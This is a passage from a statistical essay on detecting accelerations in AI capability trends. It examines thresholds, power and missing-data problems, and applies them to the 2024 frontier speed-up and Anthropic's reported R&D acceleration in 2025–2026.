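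where r is the number of readings per year and t is the time since the break. With the frontier inputs, r is 4.25, and a single test reaches 80% power after about 13 months. Doubling the number of releases would shorten this by only a fifth, because the time depends on the cube root of r.

### What clustered releases change

Clusters of releases can help or hurt the test, depending on where they fall in the series and whether their errors are independent. Epoch AI's frontier series has four models in its first 97 days, two in the next two years, and eleven after the estimated break on 8 April 2024. This table compares those release dates with evenly spaced dates over the same period, with s set to 3 points.

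| Break date | z with even spacing | z with actual dates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 27 June 2025, nine-tenths through | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The actual dates give a larger z because the early cluster and the many later models fix the two ends of the trend. But this assumes that the models' errors are independent. The first four models have ECI confidence ranges between 18 and 33 points wide, and their scores come from a small set of old benchmarks, so their errors are probably related. If all four shared one error and counted as a single reading, z for the April 2024 break would fall from 3.3 to 2.9.

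### Why models count for more than scores

If u is the standard deviation of the model-specific deviation and e is the standard deviation of the noise in one score, a model with k scores has an error variance of

u² + e²/k

More scores shrink the second term, but the total never falls below u². Suppose u is 2 points, e is 4 points, and an evaluator can collect 112 scores in total.

| Models | Scores per model | Error variance per model | z compared with the first row |
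|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 4 | 8 | 1.22 |
| 56 | 2 | 12 | 1.41 |
| 112 | 1 | 20 | 1.55 |

Even an unlimited number of scores on 14 models would give no more power than four scores each on 28 models.

The calculation assumes that the benchmark difficulties are known and that the additional models are comparable. In practice, models with only one score cannot link benchmarks, and the ECI requires at least four scores per model. Evaluators cannot increase the number of frontier releases, but they can test models they would otherwise have skipped, which helps a flagship series more than a series of record-holders.

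### What correlation costs a joint test

Adding benchmarks improves a joint test less when their scores are correlated. With these values of u and e, two benchmarks run on the same models have a correlation of u²/(u² + e²), or 0.2, so seven benchmarks carry as much information as 3.2 independent ones. If all seven change equally, the joint z is 1.8 times that of one benchmark, compared with 2.6 times if they were independent.

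Ignoring the correlation also raises the false-alarm rate. With seven benchmarks, the assumed standard error is too small by a factor of 1.48, so a test at a fixed date with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 19%. With 38 benchmarks, all run on every model, the actual rate would be 50%.

Missing scores also weaken the evidence from each benchmark. If a random 19% of a benchmark's scores are present, its expected test statistic is √0.19, or 44%, of what it would be with complete data, based on the weighted signal of Follain and colleagues.

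### Searching for the break date

A search over break dates needs a higher threshold than 1.96. Ordinary likelihood-ratio theory does not give that threshold, because the break date is undefined when there is no break.

Donald Andrews published widely used thresholds for such searches in 1993, but they do not suit a bend in a rising series because the theory behind such thresholds excludes trending variables. *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility* (Doornik, 2022) points out this restriction for a later version by Bai and Perron. When Doornik applied Bai and Perron's thresholds to a bend, the false-alarm rate was 1.5% instead of 5%, so the test was needlessly strict.

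Doornik fitted formulas to simulated test results, from which an analyst can calculate thresholds for each kind of break. These are the large-sample values for a 5% false-alarm rate when the search covers the middle 80% of the record:

| Type of break | Threshold in standard errors |
|---|---|
| Jump in a flat series | 3.12 |
| Jump in a series with a steady trend | 3.32 |
| Bend with no jump | 2.51 |

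The threshold for a bend is lower because the search amounts to fewer separate tests. Moving the bend slightly hardly changes the fitted line, so the statistics at neighbouring dates are almost the same. Using a threshold of 1.96 would give a false-alarm rate of about 18%.

A bound that the statistician Robert Davies published in 1987 provides a check. The probability that the largest statistic exceeds c in either direction is at most

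P(|Z| > c) + (V/π) × e^(−c²/2)

where Z is a standard normal variable and V measures how much the statistic varies across the candidate dates. For a bend in evenly spaced data, V is √3 × ln 9, or 3.8, if the search leaves out a tenth of the record at each end. The bound gives a cautious threshold of 2.60, close to Doornik's 2.51.

With only 17 readings, the threshold should be about 2.9, because the analyst also has to estimate the noise. Power to detect the mid-record break then falls to roughly 50%. This threshold is approximate, and a simulation would give a better one.

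Doornik's simulations also check the power formula. With 100 readings and a bend in the middle, the formula gives a z of 2.89, which implies a power of 59% at Doornik's threshold for that sample size, but the simulated power was 70%. The formula underestimates the power partly because it uses only the statistic at the true date, whereas a search can also find a large statistic at a nearby date.

Information criteria also set thresholds, but their false-alarm rates are less obvious. Epoch AI compared straight and bent lines with the BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter. On 17 independent readings with no break, the AIC would select the bent line roughly a quarter of the time, and the BIC about 13% of the time.

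### When errors depend on each other

Autocorrelation, the correlation between successive errors, can raise the false-alarm rate much further. Doornik tested for a bend in 100 simulated readings that had none, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Correlation between neighbouring errors | No correction | Standard correction | Doornik's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
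| 0.9 | 91% | 23% | 3.1% |

Doornik's test takes the larger of two corrected statistics, one from the original readings and one from the changes between readings. It worked well here, but its false-alarm rate fell to almost zero in some simulations with more complicated dependence, and a test that strict would also miss real breaks.

*Simple, Robust and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis* proposes a weighted average of two statistics, one suited to temporary errors and the other to errors that accumulate. In Doornik's simulations, a test of this kind with a target false-alarm rate of 5% had an actual rate of 0.9% when errors were independent and 17.5% when they accumulated.

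These corrections need far more data than a frontier series provides. With 17 readings, an estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.24, so it is hard to tell a correlation of 0 from one of 0.5. The irregular dates also matter. If the correlation halves every three months, it is 0.95 between models released a week apart but only 0.07 between models 352 days apart. A correction based only on release order would treat both pairs as equally correlated.

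### Testing again after every release

Twelve independent tests a year, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of 0.43% per test. For a bend with an unknown date, the lower rate raises the large-sample threshold from 2.51 to 3.36 and cuts the power for the mid-record break from 62% to 29%.

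The threshold of 3.36 is stricter than necessary for monthly tests of a growing record because the tests share most of their data. The analyst can find a better threshold by repeatedly simulating a year of tests and recording the largest statistic each time.

Trying several versions of an analysis and reporting any significant break also raises the false-alarm rate. Epoch AI prepared each of four capability series in four ways, which gives 16 combinations. If the 16 tests were independent and each used a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 56%. The true chance is lower because the tests share data, and Epoch AI does not rely on the most favourable version.

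### How well does a complete procedure work?

Ho and colleagues tested every step of a procedure, from the raw scores to the final alarm. Their appendix describes an example with 600 models released at random dates between 2020 and 2030, and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rises steadily. Capability increases by 0.35 units a year until 2027 and then accelerates. The noise in each model's capability has a standard deviation of 0.05 units.

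Each model has scores on a random 25% of the benchmarks, excluding scores below 5% or above 95%. The procedure estimates capabilities from these scores, then compares the slopes before and after the best-fitting bend in the frontier series.

The procedure detected a doubling in two to three months, with an average false-alarm rate of 38% that varied with the noise and the length of the observation period. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

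Increasing the noise eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long, close to the 4 times predicted by the power formula for a recent break. But the formula also predicts that an eightfold acceleration takes about a quarter as long to detect as a doubling, whereas Ho and colleagues found little difference, possibly because noise triggered many of the early alarms.

The false-alarm rate of a fixed ratio of slopes also varies widely with the break date. Suppose progress is a steady 12 points a year, with the same 17 readings and noise as before. For a break in the middle, a ratio of 2 would require an error of about 3.2 standard errors, which has a probability below 0.1%. For a break at the start of the last tenth, it would require an error of only about one standard error, which has a probability of 15%. Searching for the date instead of fixing it in advance raises both probabilities.

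The delay in the ECI frontier series should be longer than two to three months. With the appendix's example values and all 60 models a year in the fit, the power formula gives 80% power after 2.7 months. For the real frontier series, it gives 13 months, because that series has 4.25 models a year and three times as much noise relative to the slope change.

Random gaps make the task easier still. The simulation has about 150 scores per benchmark before it removes the extreme ones, compared with 35 in the real table. Old and new models also have the same chance of a score on any benchmark, so an error in one benchmark's estimated difficulty affects models throughout the record. In real data, such an error for a new benchmark mainly affects recent models. If a shared error raises all models in the last tenth of a four-year record by 2 points, it adds 6.7 points a year to the estimated slope change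 at the start of that period.

The main text and appendix describe different settings. For example, the main text describes tests with accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, while the appendix lists 2.5 and 5. It is therefore unclear exactly which settings produced the reported false-alarm rates.

### Setting the threshold by simulation

An analyst can account for the search, the gaps and the selection of models together by simulating the whole procedure. *Retrospective change-point detection and estimation in multivariate linear models* (2011) sets thresholds this way for a simpler problem, using 2,000 simulated series without a break.

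For an AI score table, the steps are:

1. Fit a capability scale and a trend without a break to the real table.
2. Simulate a capability for every model at its real release date, including a model-specific deviation.
3. Generate noisy scores from these capabilities, and keep only the cells that are filled in the real table.
4. Rerun the whole analysis, including the capability scale, the choice of frontier models, any filling of gaps, and the search for a break date.
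5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 2,000 times, and set the threshold at the value that the largest statistic exceeds in 5% of the simulated tables.
6. Add breaks of different sizes and dates to new simulated tables. The share of these tables that exceed the threshold is the power.

Step 4 must start from all the models, because the simulated record-holders will differ from the real ones. Alexeev and Maynard (2010) similarly adjust the thresholds of a test for random walks by repeating a data-driven selection step on simulated data. An estimated false-alarm rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points with 2,000 tables and 2.2 with 100.

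The simulation can keep the real observation pattern if the gaps depend only on release dates. If evaluators choose benchmarks based on earlier scores, or developers hide poor results, the simulation should apply the same selection to the simulated scores. For live monitoring, each simulated test should use only the scores that would have been available at the time.

The threshold also depends on the trend assumed in step 1. Simulating a straight line produces fewer large statistics than simulating a trend whose slope drifts, so a threshold based on the straight line may be too low. The analyst can repeat the simulation with several plausible amounts of drift, noise and autocorrelation.

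Resampling the real models with replacement, as Epoch AI did 2,000 times, does not replace this procedure, because measuring a false-alarm rate requires data with no break. The resampled data keep any apparent bend in the original data, even if noise caused it. Resampling does show how much the estimate depends on particular models.

### The choices compared

In this table, "derived" results were calculated under stated assumptions, "simulated" results come from artificial data, and "argued" results rest on reasoning without a numerical estimate. The percentages apply to the examples above and in earlier sections.

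| Choice | False-alarm rate | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average whatever scores exist | A change in the mix of benchmarks can create a jump or bend | The same change can hide a real break | Derived |
| Keep only complete models | Unchanged if gaps depend only on the date | Lower, especially for recent breaks | Derived |
| Use one capability scale | Errors shared by recent models can create a break | Keeps more models, but dilutes a break in one skill | Derived |
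| Mix internal and public release dates | Can create a slope change | Can hide a slope change | Derived |
| Use release order instead of dates | A change in release frequency looks like a change in pace | Can hide a real change in pace | Derived |
| Use the frontier series | More releases or noisier scores can create a bend | Leaves few readings | Derived |
| Keep only dates shared by all series | Unchanged with the correct threshold | Lower, because it discards readings | Derived |
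| Average over six months | Unchanged with the correct threshold | Expected statistic 23% smaller for a jump | Derived |
| Carry scores forward and treat days as independent | 83% at a fixed date | No real gain, and later detection of jumps | Derived |
| Interpolate and treat days as independent | About 86% at a fixed date | No real gain, and a jump becomes a gradual rise | Derived |
| Fill gaps once, then run a standard test | 29% to 100% in Liu and Chen's experiments | Can shrink a real break | Simulated for false alarms, derived for power |
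| Use multiple imputation | Close to the target if the draws allow for a break and shared deviations | Retains the uncertainty from missing scores | Argued |
| Let the slope drift in a state-space model | Fewer alarms from gradual curvature | Lower as the allowed drift increases | Derived |
| Apply MissCUSUM to rising scores | A steady trend can trigger an alarm | Subtracting the trend first loses most of the evidence for a bend | Derived |
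| Add scores for the same models | Unchanged if the test allows for shared deviations | Gains stop once the model-specific deviation dominates | Derived |
| Add comparable models | Unchanged if their errors are independent | z grows with the square root of their number | Derived |
| Treat seven correlated benchmarks as independent | 19% at a fixed date | No real gain | Derived |
| Search for a bend but keep the 1.96 threshold | About 18% | The correct threshold lowers power | Derived from Doornik's simulations |
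| Ignore an autocorrelation of 0.5 | 41% with 100 readings | A correction lowers power | Simulated |
| Test every month at 5% | Up to 46% a year | A strict correction cuts power from 62% to 29% | Derived |
| Use a fixed ratio of slopes | 38% on average | Detects a doubling in two to three months | Simulated by Ho and colleagues |
| Simulate the threshold with the real gaps | Close to the target if the simulation is realistic | The analyst can measure it directly | Argued |

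## What have these choices found in the AI record of 2022 to 2026?

Analysts have looked closely at two possible breaks in the recent record. The first is a speed-up in 2024, which now has many releases before and after it. The second is a speed-up at Anthropic from late 2025, which Anthropic first reported when the evidence came mainly from one model.

### Two verdicts on 2024 from nearly the same data

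After testing their detection procedure on artificial data, Ho and colleagues ran it on the real score table. The best-fitting break fell in April 2024, although their graph's caption gives March. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. Their rule required a ratio of 2, so the procedure did not detect an acceleration.

Epoch AI fitted the same kind of bent line to the ECI, which draws on largely the same database. Its series had 149 models, 17 of them record-holders.

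| Quantity | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Epoch AI concluded that the pace had changed, even though its ratio was smaller than the one Ho and colleagues found. The two disagree because Ho and colleagues compared the ratio with a fixed number, while Epoch AI tested whether a bent line fitted better than a straight one after a penalty for the bent line's extra parameters.

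### Does the 2024 break pass a test?

Epoch AI did not publish a test statistic, but the published AIC values are enough to recover one. They are 48.8 for the straight line, which has two parameters, and 43.6 for the bent line, which has four. The AIC is n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k, so with 17 models

48.8 − 43.6 = 17 × ln(RSS straight / RSS bent) − 4

The squared errors around the straight line are therefore e^(9.2/17), or 1.72, times those around the bent line. If the break date were known in advance, the bent line would have three free parameters and leave 14 degrees of freedom. The test statistic would then be

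F = (1.72 − 1) × 14 ≈ 10

This is a slope change of about 3.2 standard errors.

| Assumption about the date | 5% threshold for F | Chance of an F of 10 without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 4.6 | 0.7% |
| Chosen by searching | About 8.4 | About 4% |

The break passes both thresholds, but the second only narrowly. That calculation assumes independent errors of equal size, which a frontier series does not have. A simulation of the whole procedure could give a figure higher or lower than 4%.

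Epoch AI resampled the frontier data 2,000 times. The bent line had a better AIC than the straight line in 90% of the resamples and a better BIC in about 80%. The bend therefore does not depend on one or two models, but these percentages do not measure how often the method would find a bend when none exists.

### A bend, a jump or a curve?

Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, but its 90% range for the break date ends 24 days before OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. A sudden jump could explain the mismatch, because a bent line is continuous and can only approximate a jump by steepening before it.

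The published table lists the scores and dates of all 17 record-holders, so other shapes can be compared. The table below gives the AIC (lower is better) of five least-squares fits and the ECI score each predicts for a record-holder in mid-September 2026.

| Shape | Parameters | AIC | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 160 |
| Smooth quadratic curve | 3 | 46.1 | 168 |
| Jump in September 2024, same pace | 3 | 44.2 | 158 |
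| Bend on 8 April 2024 | 4 | 43.6 | 167 |
| Jump in September 2024 and a new pace | 4 | 43.0 | 165 |

The last three shapes fit about equally well. One has a jump of 7.1 points in September 2024 and no change of pace. Another combines a jump of 4.7 points with a rise in pace from 8.3 to 13.5 points a year. The September date is taken from the arrival of reasoning models, so the AIC does not count it as a parameter. Counting it would add 2 to the AIC of both jump fits and put the April bend slightly ahead.

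Data up to the end of 2025 could not settle whether the pace had changed or capability had jumped once, but a later score is good evidence that the pace rose. In September 2026 the top model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 166. The two shapes without a change of pace predict scores six and eight points too low, or about half a year of progress, while the other three come within about two points. The comparison is approximate because the index gained benchmarks and revised older scores in the meantime. It also does not show whether the change was abrupt, since the smooth curve predicts the score well too.

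### The old pace depends on four models

The size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence. The first four record-holders, Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5, were released between December 2021 and March 2022, and the record rose by 14.6 points in those 97 days. It then rose by only 8 points in almost two years, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus. The pre-break estimate of 8.3 points a year is an average over these fast and slow periods.

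Without the first four models, and with the break at the same date, the pace is 2.7 points a year before the break and 16.2 after it. The ratio of the later pace to the earlier one rises from 1.85 to about 6, far above the top of Epoch AI's 90% range. The evidence for a bend also becomes much stronger, because the remaining models lie close to the two fitted lines.

Epoch AI added the pre-2023 models to lengthen the record, and says that its conclusions do not change substantially without them. The break does remain without them, but the ratio between the earlier and later paces depends heavily on a few poorly measured models. The estimate of the later pace is much more stable, so it is a better guide to future progress.

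Changes to the later data mattered less. When Epoch AI refitted the index with the extra models, Claude 3 Haiku moved the most in the rankings, falling from 97th to 102nd. Correcting how the two lines were joined moved the estimated break by one day.

### Forecasting instead of testing

In April 2026, Epoch AI returned to the question in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, using a method that did not depend on a single break date. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks.

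Epoch AI tested curves ranging from the slowest-growing, a straight line, to the fastest, a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The others were a line with an optional bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and four kinds of smooth acceleration. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the prediction errors over the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the test. It did this for record-holders, named flagship releases, and two daily series that filled the gaps between records.

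Three of the measures showed acceleration under all four preparations. Across those three, two separate lines predicted best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress about two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

The agreement between preparations is reassuring because release frequency affects the flagship series much less than the record-holders. The agreement among three of the four measures is weaker evidence than it appears, because the mathematics index and the ECI share some benchmarks, and all three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on such tasks, so progress there may have sped up more than elsewhere.

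WeirdML V2 fits this explanation. A straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But with so little data from before reasoning models, the test could easily have missed a real bend. The result therefore does not confirm a steady pace, and it is only weak evidence against a speed-up elsewhere.

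### Do the ECI and METR's time horizon confirm each other?

Both groups of researchers cite METR's time horizon as support. Ho and colleagues note that METR had found that the doubling time may have shortened in 2024 from seven months to four, which would make growth 1.75 times as fast. Epoch AI's own fit to the METR data gives a smaller speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

The time horizons in Epoch AI's table show where the change comes from. The doubling times below use only the first and last model of each period.

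| Period | Time horizon in minutes | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (November 2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.04 to 5.4 | 5.7 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 5.4 to 18.7 | 8.5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18.7 to 289 | 4.3 months |

The slow period after GPT-4 appears here too. The latest doubling time depends heavily on Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon has a confidence interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes. If its horizon were at the lower end, the doubling time would be 6.7 months.

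A mistake in the estimated difficulty of new benchmarks could bend the ECI. But if METR's series bends too, that mistake is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because METR uses a different set of tasks and does not need to link dozens of benchmarks.

However, the two series are far from independent. Epoch AI's table has time horizons for 33 models, 26 of which also have an ECI score. Across these 26, the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon have a correlation of about 0.94. The correlation is still 0.82 after a straight-line trend in release date is removed from both, because a model that is unusually strong for its date tends to do well on both measures. Two series with a correlation of 0.82 carry as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

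This probably overstates the overlap between the two frontier series. Some of the correlation reflects differences between large and small models, and small models rarely set records. Only four models, GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5, set a record on both measures. But the two series share developers, training methods and release timing. Their agreement supports the view that AI models changed, but it does not provide two independent tests of when they changed.

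### A bend that rests on one model

The second break was much harder to judge because it appeared at the end of the data. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its AECI slope ratio in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic split the frontier of its own models at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and divided the slope after the split by the slope before it. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the split.

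Most of that range follows from simple arithmetic. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through its earlier frontier models, a line that rose 13.6 points a year. If the bend came with Claude Opus 4.6, 61 days earlier, the pace must have increased by 35 points a year to produce that gap, and the ratio is 3.6. If it came with Claude Opus 4.5, 134 days earlier, the pace need only have increased by 16 points a year, and the ratio is 2.2. The same high score near the end of a series can therefore produce very different ratios, depending on where the bend is placed.

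Whether Mythos Preview's 5.8-point distance from the trend line is unusual depends on how widely the earlier models scatter around that line. If the line is fitted to eight evenly spaced models, a new model just beyond them has to miss it by 3.1 times the standard deviation of that scatter to be significant at the 5% level. Mythos Preview's miss would be significant if the standard deviation were below 1.9 points. The measurement error in its own score was probably about 1.9 points or more, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for it and a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered its score.

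Anthropic gave several reasons for trusting the measurement. The earlier trend had been steady, so a real departure should stand out. Removing families of benchmarks and groups of models left the ratio relatively stable, although Anthropic writes that the size of the bend varied significantly across such changes. Anthropic also refitted the whole scale at each past release date, using only the data available then.

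That last check addresses a problem specific to recent models. Their scores are incomplete, so the fit may overestimate a new model until later scores correct it. If every earlier release had also looked like a break on its first day and then settled back onto the line, the bend at Mythos Preview would be weak evidence of a break. The refits put the earlier releases in the same position as the new one, which a comparison with their present scores would not do.

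Anthropic concluded that its trajectory had bent upwards, but that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. Its main reason was that, after interviewing the people involved, it traced the gains it could identify to human research done with little help from the AI models of the time. Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, partly because new ideas also need computing power for experiments. It added that the bend reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, so the bend could not be used to measure that model's contribution.

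Anthropic also described the slope ratio as a way to rule out acceleration by AI, because AI could not be speeding up capabilities if they had not sped up at all. This works only if the test has enough power to detect a speedup. On a frontier series, a doubling of the pace can take more than a year to detect, so a ratio near 1 a few months after a change would have been only weak evidence against acceleration.

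### What the next releases did to the verdict

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced. In its system card, Anthropic placed the model 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the historical scatter. This weakened the case for a lasting acceleration because it suggested that Mythos Preview's gain might be a one-off that came from a larger class of model.

The slope ratio did not change, however, because Opus 4.7 was not a record-holder. With the old line held fixed and the bend at Opus 4.6, including Opus 4.7 lowers the ratio from 3.6 for Mythos Preview alone to 2.3 for the two models together. A frontier rule therefore leaves out releases that could show a return to the old trend. The same rule later kept Claude Opus 5 out of the calculation.

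By August the evidence pointed the other way. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

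The autumn system cards continued in this direction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. These figures should not be read as one series, because some describe how fast capability scores rise and others how much AI helps researchers, and because Anthropic changed the set of evaluations behind the AECI during the year.

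The new estimates are lower than April's 4.3 but much better supported. If the break came in October 2025, the time since the break doubled from six months to twelve between April and October 2026. If the release rate and noise level stayed constant, the same change in slope would be about 2.8 times as many standard errors from zero.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

The most detailed study of this second break is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures:

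| Analysis | AECI growth since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The analysis choices matter more than the sampling error. On a ratio scale, the range of estimates across choices is about one and a half times as wide as the confidence interval, and the low end of that range is close to no change. The confidence interval is also too narrow if METR picked October 2025 after seeing the scores. Using other evidence as well, METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

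Mowshowitz writes that the public models in METR's data could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but that the unreleased models in the data make that explanation untenable. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with several selections of models and agreed that a jump alone does not fit, but found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. As in 2024, the data support a faster pace more clearly than they support any particular shape of change.

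Adding internal models only at the end of the series could by itself raise the ratio. If an unreleased model enters two months before it would have reached the public, then at the old pace of about 15 points a year, the series is about 2.5 points ahead of a public-only series. Over a final segment of one year, this could raise the ratio by as much as 0.17. That is almost as large as the difference between the 1.7 in the Haiku card and METR's 1.9, but much too small to explain the whole speed-up.

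METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The comparison also relies on the AECI's sparse link between internal and public benchmarks.

METR partly supports Anthropic's April verdict on causes. It thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and it tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration behind the current pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

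The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The AECI's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the AECI alone cannot show whether the true ratio is above or below 2.

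Public tests give outsiders limited help in checking. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reviewed public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### One break or one for each developer?

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments, responded to METR's findings with an argument that connects the two breaks. On this account, the 2024 speed-up happened mainly at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled in the same way. The industry did not speed up twice, so Anthropic's break might be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

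Epoch AI's table, which ends in December 2025, supports the first half of this argument. These rates use the first and last model of each period.

| Developer | Period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 (March 2022) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o1 (December 2024) | 23 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 9.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 11.6 |
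| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12.5 |

OpenAI's models made a large jump in late 2024 and then improved about twice as fast as before. The rate of improvement for Anthropic's models hardly changed in 2024, though the estimate of their earlier rate depends on Claude 2, whose score has a confidence range 19 points wide.

The second half of the argument is harder to judge because these scores would show the same doubling of the pace whether it came from reinforcement learning or from AI systems helping with research. Both could have contributed. METR bases its case for AI as the main cause on the redacted evidence, not on the shape of the AECI series.

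If the developers sped up at different times, a joint test for a shared date is a poor way to detect it. Suppose OpenAI's series changes by 3 standard errors in 2024 and Anthropic's does not change. A test of OpenAI's series alone would detect the break, but an equally weighted test of both series, assuming they are independent, gives a statistic of 3/√2, or about 2.1, which is below the threshold for a search over dates.
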